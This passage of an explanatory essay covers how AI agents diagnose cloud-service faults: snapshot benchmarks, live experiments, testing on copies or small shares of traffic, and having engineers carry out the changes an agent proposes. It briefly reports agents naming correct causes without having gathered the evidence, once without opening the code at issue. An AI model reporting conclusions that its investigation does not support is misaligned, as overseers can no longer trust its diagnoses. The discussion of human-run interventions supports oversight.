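*Cloud-OpsBench* takes the opposite approach and fixes the evidence in advance. Its developers created 754 faults of 57 types in a live Kubernetes cluster. After confirming that a fault caused the expected symptoms, they ran 12 diagnostic tools on every relevant pod, service and file and stored the outputs. For the larger of the two test applications, they stored about 1,700 outputs per fault.

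An agent later investigates by calling the same tools, and software returns the stored answers. The agent chooses what to look at, as it would on a live system, but it can't disturb anything. Every agent sees the same incident.

On average, eleven models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases in an online shop with 11 services, and in 49% in a ticket-booking system with 41. The best scores were 78% and 68%. Many correct answers lacked support. GPT-5 was right without having collected the required evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases, almost half of its correct answers. One agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds.

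This happens partly because agents stop reading too soon. In a simple loop, GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38% of the ticket cases. When the developers connected it to the coding agent Codex, with the same limit on tool calls, that rose to 81%, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

Newer models can learn more from recorded evidence. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on telemetry from 90 past failures, which they could search however they chose. Agents using the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, named the right component as their first answer in 74% to 87% of cases. In one failure, log messages about refused connections to an inventory service rose from 43 to 609 while successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to zero, which was enough to locate the fault without an experiment. But the test scored only whether agents found where a fault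 was, not why it had happened, and it excluded cases whose telemetry showed no sign of the fault.

*Cloud-OpsBench* similarly keeps only faults that leave the required evidence in the snapshot, so neither test can show how often a real outage needs an experiment. A snapshot of the payment service couldn't show whether raising the connection limit would reduce latency, or whether the fault would return a day after a restart. Snapshots also leave out events from long before the fault or after the capture. If an agent requests data the developers didn't store, it gets an error or an empty result, which it could mistake for evidence that nothing was wrong. *SREGym* objects that snapshots remove the most important skill, which is forming a theory, testing it and watching how the system responds.

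### Watching, asking and changing

*A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes passive observation, active information gathering and intervention. The middle category is useful, and a simple contrast between observation and experiment leaves it out. In the payment incident, an agent that reads the alert is observing passively. If it asks for one pod's memory because it suspects the cache, it is gathering information actively. If it raises the connection limit to see what happens, it is intervening. A snapshot allows active gathering but not intervention. On a live system the boundary is less clear, because even a query can disturb what it measures (the probe effect).

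Zhu and Chang learned from their own mistake how misleading an intervention can be. They had planted faults in a simulated decision-making program (not a language model) and compared two methods of finding them. The methods gave identical answers in all 12 cases. An audit showed that one of the tests intervened on exactly the component that contained the planted fault, then turned the response into a finding that named that component, so neither method had to work out the answer.

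The restart in the payment incident was a similarly flawed test, because latency would have fallen whichever explanation was right. A useful test must have a possible result that would count against the theory.

A diagnosis needs a comparison even when the records are good. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, investigated their own share-trading system, which AI agents had helped to modify while it was in use. The account lost 14.8% from March to June 2026, while the market index rose, and then gained 15.2% in the next three months. The code and settings had changed along the way, and the records didn't show which version had produced each recommendation, so the results don't establish that a model struggled in unusual conditions and then recovered.

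They separate four kinds of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Applied to the payment service, they would be:

1. An outcome: payments took two seconds.
2. A symptom relative to some reference: payments were slower than last week.
3. An attribution to part of the system: the delay arose in the payment service.
4. A cause: the unlimited cache produced the delay.

Liu and Chen argue that even complete provenance can't establish the fourth kind of claim by itself. It can show which version ran, but not what would have happened with another version. To establish that, an investigator needs an intervention, a natural experiment (an event that happens to change only one thing) or a well-justified argument about what would otherwise have happened. Someone other than the investigator can carry out the intervention.

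### Testing on a copy

An agent can have every intervention privilege on a copy of the payment service without endangering customers. The main drawbacks are the computing power and time required. *Cloud-OpsBench* notes that each run on a test cluster requires a clean system, realistic traffic, a fresh fault, a check that the fault took hold and a full reset afterwards.

Unlike a disk, a running service can only be copied approximately. The same fault can vary in severity and duration from run to run, because these also depend on traffic, available resources and requests already in progress. *Cloud-OpsBench* reports that 46 of its 800 planned faults never produced stable or diagnosable symptoms.

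The copy of the payment system would start with an empty cache and no customers, so it might run normally for hours. It would also need a stand-in for the real card network, and the stand-in could hide a fault in how the payment system and the network interact. If a suspected cause does no harm on the copy, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless in production.

### Testing on a small share of traffic

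A test on live traffic keeps the real customers and the real card network. The engineers could send a random 1% of payments to new pods with the suspect configuration, and another random 1% to new pods with the old one. Both groups need new pods because a newly started pod has an empty cache, which might make it faster than the existing pods whatever its configuration. Because the assignment is random, comparing the groups estimates the effect of the configuration.

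Customers bear any harm from the experiment. If the configuration raises the share of slow payments from 2% to 3%, the engineers need about 3,800 payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 payments a second, that takes two hours with 1% of traffic per group, or 13 minutes with 10%. Either way, about 38 customers get a slow payment they would otherwise have avoided. The slower test does less damage per minute if the configuration turns out to be much worse than expected.

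Small tests can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. In one *SREGym* problem, an application receives 3,000 requests a second, with very short time limits and up to 30 retries. A brief shortage of processor time starts a flood of repeated requests that continues after the shortage ends. A test on 1% of traffic would probably never start that flood. The test traffic and the remaining traffic may also share a database, in which case a bad configuration could slow both and hide the difference.

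Random selection can also miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of payment. When Zhu and Chang ran experiments after fixing their test, detection depended more on how much traffic a fault touched than on how much of the component they had altered. The engineers may therefore need to deliberately include more of the rare payments.

### Letting somebody else run the test

Du and colleagues recommend letting a read-only agent specify a test that would distinguish between the remaining explanations, while an administrator stays responsible for any intervention. They also advise keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, what was done and whether the service recovered. They run such systems but haven't measured how well this advice works.

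In the payment incident, the agent could ask an engineer to raise the connection limit on one pod without restarting it. The agent would record its predictions first, so that it can't easily reinterpret a result that contradicts them as a success. If a shortage of connections is the cause, that pod's latency should fall and stay low. If the cache is the cause, memory should keep filling and the long pauses should continue. The engineer makes the change, and the monitoring system records the result.

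Having an engineer run the experiment takes staff time, and the fault may change or disappear while the agent waits. The agent also can't follow up a surprising result immediately. The engineer might do something slightly different from what the agent asked, so the record has to describe what the engineer actually did.

The other party also has to use some judgement. An engineer who pastes in the agent's commands without reading them is no more of a check than AOI's Executor, which acts on the planning agent's instructions.

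At the Advanced Photon Source, a server called BAIT MCP passes an agent's requests to the program that runs the measurements. The agent can read a device during a measurement, but the program rejects requests to change one because the measurement occupies the only slot for such operations. This keeps the agent from spoiling a measurement in progress, but it doesn't prevent a person or another program from adjusting the device directly. When the slot is free, BAIT MCP itself doesn't require approval for changes.

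The engineers should still copy an affected pod's memory before running any test on the live payment service. In this incident, that copy would probably have made the test unnecessary.
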